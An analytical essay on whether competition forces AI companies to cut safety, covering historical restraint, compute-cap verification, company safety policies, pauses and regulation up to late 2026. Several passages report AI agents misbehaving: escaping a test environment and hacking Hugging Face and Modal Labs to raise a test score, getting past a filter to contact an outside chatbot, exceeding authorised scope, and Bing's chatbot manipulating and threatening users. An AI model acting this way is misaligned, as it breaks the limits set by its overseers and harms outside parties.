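Famous treaties may not show how often people hold back. Maas thinks we underestimate restraint because we remember the weapons that exist and pay less attention to those that people proposed and dropped. His examples of abandoned weapons include the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and radioactive "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. Soviet officials also cancelled an early national computer network, and English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived decades late because money and hardware had gone to a rival approach.

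Several of these cases look more like lack of demand than restraint. It's hard to think of a military use for a 10-gigaton bomb that a smaller one wouldn't serve. Nuclear-powered aircraft were heavy, expensive and dangerous, and long-range missiles did the job better. Weak batteries were surely part of the reason electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century, though Maas says it was because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. When the American defence research agency DARPA closed its ten-year programme on "machines that think" in the early 1990s, it moved the money to computing projects with more immediate uses.

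Maas accepts that some projects ended because they seemed unworkable or redundant, others because of political infighting, and only a few because of real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He still concludes that the record is better than we would expect from rational self-interest. To establish that, he would need an estimate of which choice would have served the actor's self-interest in each case, and nobody has such an estimate for most of the cases on his list.

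The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research organisation AI Impacts, collects only cases where somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and held back out of concern about harm that wouldn't directly affect them. This definition excludes weapons given up because they were useless. It also excludes restraint out of fear for oneself, which matters for AI because a company that held back for fear of its own destruction would be as good a counterexample to the premise that competition forces companies to race as one that held back out of concern for others.

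The most striking example in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, is geoengineering. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might prevent $1–10 trillion of damage from global warming a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion. But scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments, and no government has done it on a large scale. Another example is deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers to test covid vaccines. This might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

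AI Impacts thinks the best reason to doubt these cases is that it's unclear who would have collected the benefit. Pfizer and Moderna could sell every dose they made whenever approval came, so a month's head start was worth less to them than to the public. This objection is weaker for geoengineering, because a country that received only 5 per cent of the benefit would still gain at least $50 billion a year for at most $10 billion. But AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates benefits on this scale to the middle of the century, so a government that waits loses little for now. It also avoids quarrels with neighbours whose rainfall might change. The gains from geoengineering are large but not yet quick, so this case doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues either.

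The covid trials are a better guide to how restraint can last even when it leads to large losses. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful, but rarely for refusing something useful. These incentives may well have caused deaths in 2020. Companies would find it hard to hurry an AI regulator who faced the same incentives, unless they could go to another country.

Someone who believes technology follows a fixed path could also dismiss older examples because they come from societies that weren't properly technological. In *No True Scotland*, Maas finds that each of the usual ways of drawing that line fails. For instance, if a civilisation is defined as a society with roads, writing and a standing army, then it is true by definition that all civilisations developed them. He wants historians to count unusual societies as evidence and then argue about how much weight they deserve. This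 is sensible, but for the race premise they should often get little weight. Heilbroner thought that market competition makes technical change more regular, and we can't learn how often competitors resist competitive pressure from a society that had little of it.

### Could anyone check a limit on AI?

The most powerful AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, so chips could serve the purpose that tonnage served in the 1922 naval treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three things that an agreement might need: locating the chips, confirming that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of safety tests are authentic. Its example rule is a cap on the computing used in training. A rule based on whether each system was safe would be better, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety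 well enough to write one.

A cap on the size of training runs is attractive because it would be hard to break in secret. Suppose an agreement forbids runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations, and a chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. A company would need about 116,000 chips to finish a run of that size in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would use around 160 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from satellites or the electricity company. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need almost 32 years to finish the same run.

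Unfortunately, training methods improve. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years the secret site could train an equally capable model in 14 months. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses. Developers would also respond to a limit on training by working on better methods or getting more out of existing models, much as navies put their effort into cruisers when battleships were limited.

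Finding chips resembles finding nuclear material, since both come from a few demanding industrial processes. But enriched uranium has few civilian uses, whereas the same chips are used to train models, answer customers' questions and run scientific simulations. AI Impacts points out that anyone can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, while a data centre training a new AI may look like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. They could, for example, rerun a sample of the work to see whether it matches the company's records, or restrict how fast groups of chips exchange data, because large training runs depend on fast connections.

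Confirming the tests is more like inspecting for biological weapons. A developer could show inspectors one model and use another, and proving that the two are the same might mean revealing the company's most valuable secrets. The United States gave a similar reason for rejecting biological weapons inspections in 2001.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging comparison. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to supply outsiders with advanced chips and the machines that produce them, because a few companies make nearly all of both. However, no chemical company's future depended on CFCs, and no instrument can detect a dangerous model the way air sampling detects CFCs. There is also not yet a safer substitute that does everything the most capable AI does.

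Cloning and embryo editing show that a shared sense of what is unacceptable can restrain a technology without inspectors. But that taboo took hold before anyone had built a career on cloning people. AI Impacts doubts that scientists can make a taboo of a subject as large and well funded as AI. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology took years to pay off and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI has customers at every stage and many competing developers, and Maas judged in 2022 that public aversion to it was weak or absent.

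By autumn 2026 the United States and China had agreed only to hold a dialogue about AI, so this is all still hypothetical. How good the checks would have to be depends on the kind of danger. The ozone layer could withstand some illegal factories, because the damage grew with the amount of gas and the authorities had time to find them. Much of the harm from AI may likewise grow with the number of carelessly built systems in use, and then an agreement would still prevent most of it even if a few parties cheated. But if a single system could cause a catastrophe, one successful secret project would be enough to make the agreement fail.

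## Launches, shortened tests and weakened promises by AI companies

No treaty limits frontier AI, so each company decides how long to test a model, when to release it and what to promise about it. The best cases for the race premise are decisions since 2022 in which a careful company became less careful after a rival acted or seemed about to. Companies have also delayed and withheld models, so these cases don't show how often competition makes companies less cautious.

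### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 and was still testing it. According to the New York Times, its managers feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and in mid-November they told staff to get one ready using an older model. ChatGPT went public about two weeks later, on 30 November. The Atlantic reported that the rumoured rival was Anthropic, which had a chatbot but was holding it back and did not launch it until months later.

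OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and said it wanted to learn from users. The company had long argued that people adapt better to AI if it arrives in small steps, and developers could already buy access to similar models. Many employees expected little interest. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, said in 2024 that the board learned of the launch from Twitter. That was poor oversight, but it also suggests that managers thought the product was minor.

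Google is a better example of a reluctant company. It had kept LaMDA, a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT, from general use. In December 2022 its leaders told employees that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Later that month the New York Times reported that they had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and in January it reported that they planned to "recalibrate" the risk they would accept in new products. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023. Bloomberg then reported that a Google manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready. The manager said that she had passed their concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

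ChatGPT clearly changed what Google did, but it's less clear that Google had no choice. Bard arrived almost four months after ChatGPT, and by the spring of 2025 Google's models were among the best in the world, although ChatGPT still had more users. Google's earlier caution also protected its business, since a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for search advertising.

### Bing

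On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI released that model. Within days it had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, insisted to another user that the year was 2022, and threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, explaining that long ones could confuse the model. It began to relax the limit a few days later.

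Microsoft said it could only improve its Bing chatbot by letting the public use it. But the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model into Bing without more training. In 2024 Microsoft admitted that it had tested an early GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test.

Competition explains the timing, but Microsoft competed willingly. Bing had about 3 per cent of the world's searches, and Microsoft estimated that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market would be worth $2 billion in revenue. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Microsoft was acting out of ambition, and a company with nothing to fear from Google might have done the same. A year later, Bing's share of searches had risen by less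 than a percentage point.

### Testing in days

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the safety tests for the most dangerous capabilities into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

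In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. Some had less than a week to test the o3 model before its release. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. METR, a non-profit that tests models for developers, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. By April competition had become much fiercer. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong and very cheap model in January, and Google had taken the lead on several benchmarks in March.

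OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI wrote that it wanted faster tests because new methods could improve a model without as much extra training, so it could release better models more often. That reason has little to do with rivals. Every model the policy covers goes through automated tests with preset warning scores. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, can then ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

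Automated tests would make sense even for a monopolist if they caught the same dangers as longer ones, but they may miss dangers that take months to find. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but reported that more powerful models are available before such studies finish. A company without rivals could wait for the results before releasing a more powerful model.

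Precise percentages for how much companies have cut their testing, or how little of their budget goes to safety, circulate online without a source. They deserve little trust, because no developer appears to publish a consistent record of either. Someone could, for example, get a cut of about 96 per cent by comparing the six months that covered all of OpenAI's work to make GPT-4 safer with the one week that covered only some of the tests on GPT-4o. That percentage would be meaningless, because the two periods cover different work on different models and the figures come from different sources.

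The few figures with a known origin measure something narrower than what AI companies spend on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later it dissolved the team, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never come close to getting that share. In 2025 Anthropic forecast that the security needed for its more dangerous models would occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, a figure that included work only loosely related to security. Researchers at Georgetown University have estimated that about 2 per cent of published AI research concerns safety, but they counted papers, not company spending.

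### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI published the new framework four days after the Financial Times article, as The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Fortune (2025) reported that critics quickly picked out a clause about models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in improving AI itself. A High model might, for instance, help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. Under the clause, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in the same area.

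To use the clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, which OpenAI describes as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards normally stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50. OpenAI's policy would allow it to lower its own figure to 60 if it said so publicly and thought the extra danger was small. It might well think so because of the displacement premise: a determined terrorist could use the rival's model instead.

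The floor is weak because it depends on the least careful developer. If a third company had the same clause, it could also drop to 60, and both would still be more protective than the rival. If the rival had no safeguards at all, almost anything would count as more protective. The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from going that far, because two easy sources of help are probably worse than one, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

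Under the same framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are good enough. A careless rival can therefore affect an ordinary decision even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause.

When OpenAI adopted the clause, it didn't point to any rival that had released such a model, and it wrote that even its own best models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected the pressure and wanted to be free to respond to it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard.

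### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late documentation

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, after two months in which DeepSeek, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had launched major models. It didn't publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limits, until 16 April. The card was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it contained very little about dangerous capabilities. Google had signed voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024 to report on the safety of its most powerful models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the 2024 commitment.

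Google answered that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety beforehand, and that it had always planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Publishing the card late doesn't mean the testing was late, but hundreds of thousands of people could use the model in the meantime, and outsiders had no way to check what Google had done.

Competition is a weak explanation for missing safety documents, since a company that has finished its tests needs little time to write them up. xAI published none with Grok 3, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which faced the same rivals in the same weeks, published theirs on the day they released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. In April 2025 OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The lack of a deadline or penalty in the voluntary commitments probably explains more. Since January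 2026 a California law has required frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

### Anthropic's pause promise

Anthropic made the boldest promise of any of these companies and later withdrew it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. A footnote added that dangerous models at other companies would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

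The promise had always had an exception, which grew over time. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | How rivals could change this |
|---|---|---|
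| September 2023 | Whenever its safety measures lagged behind its models | It might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Whenever it couldn't put the required safeguards, or equally good temporary ones, in place | It might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent ones |
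| Since February 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures | Without either condition, it makes no promise to delay |

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was strict on paper. Anthropic would have to delete any dangerous model it failed to secure and stop training others as capable. It added that such steps "should rarely be necessary", because temporary measures would usually be enough.

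Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The promise to delay now applies only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and only in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
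- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying.

In the policy, Anthropic promises to hold back if it has no close rival or if the whole field has become careful, but it makes no promise if a rival is close behind and careless.

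Anthropic's reasoning also follows the race premise. If one developer paused while others went on, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. The company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", meaning that no rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

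Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives a rather different explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the main reason was to fix design flaws. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky thought the old policy would then require the company to protect them against government hackers. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years. RAND has described its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". The old policy therefore gave staff a reason to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous, because concluding otherwise could do enormous damage to the company. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure.

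This explanation partly depends on competition, since a pause of years would be much less damaging if everyone else paused too. Karnofsky denies that the race is a coordination problem, although the policy he helped write describes it as a collective-action problem. He believes that some companies close to the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. This would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains if only the other holds back. The disagreement is about whether those companies would want everyone to slow down. If they wouldn't, a trustworthy agreement would not be enough, and somebody would have to compel them.

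Critics had less charitable explanations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If so, people thought they had been promised a policy without the exception in the small print. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's leaders, including its president, who is married to Karnofsky, stood to become very rich when the company went public.

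Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including the filters it introduced in May 2025 against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the cost of the filters was reasonable. Karnofsky thinks the company wouldn't have made them as robust without something like the old policy. Williams and Freund point out that for future safeguards, Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from a lower one and raises it if rivals are careful or far behind. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new safety reports that came with it.

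### Did competition bend these decisions or settle them?

Companies under the same competitive pressure did not consistently behave alike, and those that held out did not consistently suffer badly, as they would have if competition settled such decisions. OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out in two weeks while it kept GPT-4 in testing for months. Google came late to chatbots and recovered, while Microsoft gained little in search despite coming early. In early 2025, four competing companies treated their safety documents in three different ways.

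The race premise is about what happens to those who would rather hold back, and neither Nadella nor the managers who launched ChatGPT fit that description very well. Google in 2022 does, and so do the OpenAI testers who wanted more time, but the testers worked for a company whose leaders could have given them more time.

Competition seems mostly to have shifted launch dates by weeks or months and weakened precautions that customers couldn't see and the law didn't require. Even these limited changes can be dangerous. If some of GPT-4's worst abilities took two months to find, a week of tests on a stronger model might miss something important.

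Anthropic's retreat is the best evidence for a stronger claim. The company kept the safeguards it could manage and dropped its promise of safeguards that might delay it by years, before keeping that promise had lost it ground to any rival. But no frontier developer has yet had to decide whether to stop for a year or more with a careless rival close behind, and delays of weeks tell us little about what it would do.

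## Delays, pauses and requests for binding law by AI companies

Several frontier developers have delayed a model release or a training run for weeks or months. These cases test the displacement premise, because we can ask how far each company fell behind by waiting.

### The first Claude and Claude Mythos

In March 2023 Anthropic explained that it had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. This was apparently the chatbot whose rumoured release made OpenAI rush to release ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, ChatGPT was already famous.

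Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed public chatbots by about half a year at most, and OpenAI took the consumer market. But Anthropic later recovered commercially. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and press reports put OpenAI's above $40 billion. The two companies may not count revenue the same way.

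In 2026 Anthropic held back a much more powerful model, Claude Mythos. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the company revealed on 7 April that Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, some nearly two decades old. Anthropic restricted access instead of releasing the model publicly. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation comes from Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a programmer hostile to the company.

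Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but his estimate is plausible. Fortune (2026) reported that by July American officials had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to be similar in capability to Anthropic's newest models. A delay like this can still do some good after rivals catch up, because the makers of vulnerable software can use the time to repair it.

Some of that summer's delays were involuntary. Fortune also reported that Anthropic had to suspend two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These delays don't show whether companies can restrain themselves, but they count against the no-coordination premise, since one government held back both leading companies within about two months, with few published rules.

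### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

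On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter and questioned a chatbot outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI ended the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with access to tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. Eight days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

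Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so a rival gained at least an opening. OpenAI later said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of a developer refusing to launch an unsafe model while close rivals kept launching theirs. It is weaker evidence that companies will accept a loss for the public's sake, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A model that exceeds its instructions can delete a customer's files or break into a stranger's computer in the customer's name, so the payoff premise was probably false in this case. A model that worked perfectly for its buyers but helped a few of them build weapons would be a harder test.

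### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's next delay was the best known of several steps that the company had taken on its own and that Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of data. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

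Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI* that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make later models more capable.

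Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it by stopping for six weeks while its rival keeps working at the same speed. The company also misses more progress during a pause when AI is improving faster. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that speed, six weeks produce about as much progress as three months did before.

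### What the sceptics doubt

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody else saw the original date or will see when training starts, and the company decides when it has done enough. The same question applies to the 14-day rule, which exempts safety work, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

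Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. There it said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It included this among the risks to investors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and, after listing, to everyone else as leadership. But Tech Trenches does believe that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk also makes the prospectus the best evidence for the delay.

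Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A delay in pretraining does not reduce a company's sales in the current quarter, because customers would not have seen the model for months.

Independent evaluators inside the company could settle some of these doubts by comparing the training schedule with records of chip use, if the company gave them enough access. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

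### Did rivals gain?

Google did not slow down, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It says that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. This account comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan attack on Amodei, but the releases were public. They show that Google had models ready while OpenAI was repairing its safeguards. They can't show how far Anthropic's delay will set it back, because Google must have trained those models before the delay began. Any setback should become visible in 2027, when Anthropic would otherwise have been selling its next generation of models.

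OpenAI's revenue seems to have grown during its pauses. Axios reported on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, compared with the mid-August figure of just over $40 billion. Both numbers are uncertain, and GPT-6 Astra launched between the two dates. Revenue might have grown faster without the pauses.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. The price fell below that the following week, and on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, it rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, because the index compiler MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at the close. Investors had also known about the delay since October and still paid $81 billion for shares in the offering, which suggests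 that they didn't expect a delay of a month or so to be ruinous.

None of the companies that held back has lost its place at the frontier, which is evidence against the strongest form of the displacement premise, that a company loses its place if it holds back at all. But these pauses were short, and they overlapped, and a company loses less by waiting when its closest rival is also delayed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself.

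### Why the companies ask for a law

Anthropic thinks a longer stop would be different. Downes's commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is the displacement premise, and it explains why a company would want a law that slows everybody.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved as a swarm devoted to a goal nobody had set. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time,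 but now he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

He promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever other companies did. He wanted the slowdown to come through agreements, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. In most industries, competitors who agreed to release better products more slowly would be forming an illegal cartel, so he wanted the American government to make talks on such agreements possible. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had committed itself only to being monitored, and that any slowdown always depended on others. The six-week delay partly answers that criticism.

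By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation with five elements that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares these elements with what Anthropic was already doing, based on Parekh's summary, Mowshowitz's post and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does without a law |
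|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, as well as at release; disclosure of serious incidents | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed third party, with power to block releases and internal training | Tests its models before release, with some outside testers |
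| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company with access like an employee's | Has admitted evaluators, though with limits on what they see |
| Speed limit on AI that improves AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build the next one | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that a company may not cross without matching safeguards | The delay of six weeks and the hold on general releases |

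Under the law, the wait in the fourth row would be four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has chosen for itself. The difference is a rough measure of how cautious the company believes it can be on its own, though Amodei calls its own steps experiments and may just be starting small.

### OpenAI's proposal and the White House accord

On the same day, 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They defend competition, which in their view drives progress, gives people choice and prevents concentrations of power. But they want every frontier developer to accept two limits. The first is a ceiling that keeps superintelligence from becoming too much smarter than people, and that rises as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is a requirement to show that safeguards are sufficient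 before passing each new capability threshold.

The companies want common rules so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. OpenAI added that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. In a stag hunt, that uncertainty alone can make both sides careless.

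Altman and Brockman suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the right next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is about 10, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI will publish its own progress on this measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive, so rivals could at least see how fast it is moving. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, which is presumably why OpenAI would use other evaluations as well. Tech Trenches complains that the proposal contains no numerical threshold, timetable or body to enforce it.

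On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had already signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public. For the same reason, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". In 1863 Staffordshire's potters had reached a similar view of agreements among manufacturers.

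### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that he called the company's warnings part of a strategy "based on fear-mongering".

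David Sacks replied to the September essay by telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI need nobody's permission to slow down, because together they are the frontier by any reasonable measure and claim that their lead is growing. He said they also have good business reasons to slow down, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose a developer to enormous product liability claims. If the two companies insist on getting their preferred regulations before they slow down, he wrote, people will know that regulation was what they wanted all along.

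Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that the companies would benefit because an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a challenger with revenue of $200 million would spend 25 per cent. The article adds that some of Anthropic's investors fund the groups that campaign for AI safety and would supply the regulator with experts. Both Sacks and Townhall question whether METR is independent of Anthropic.

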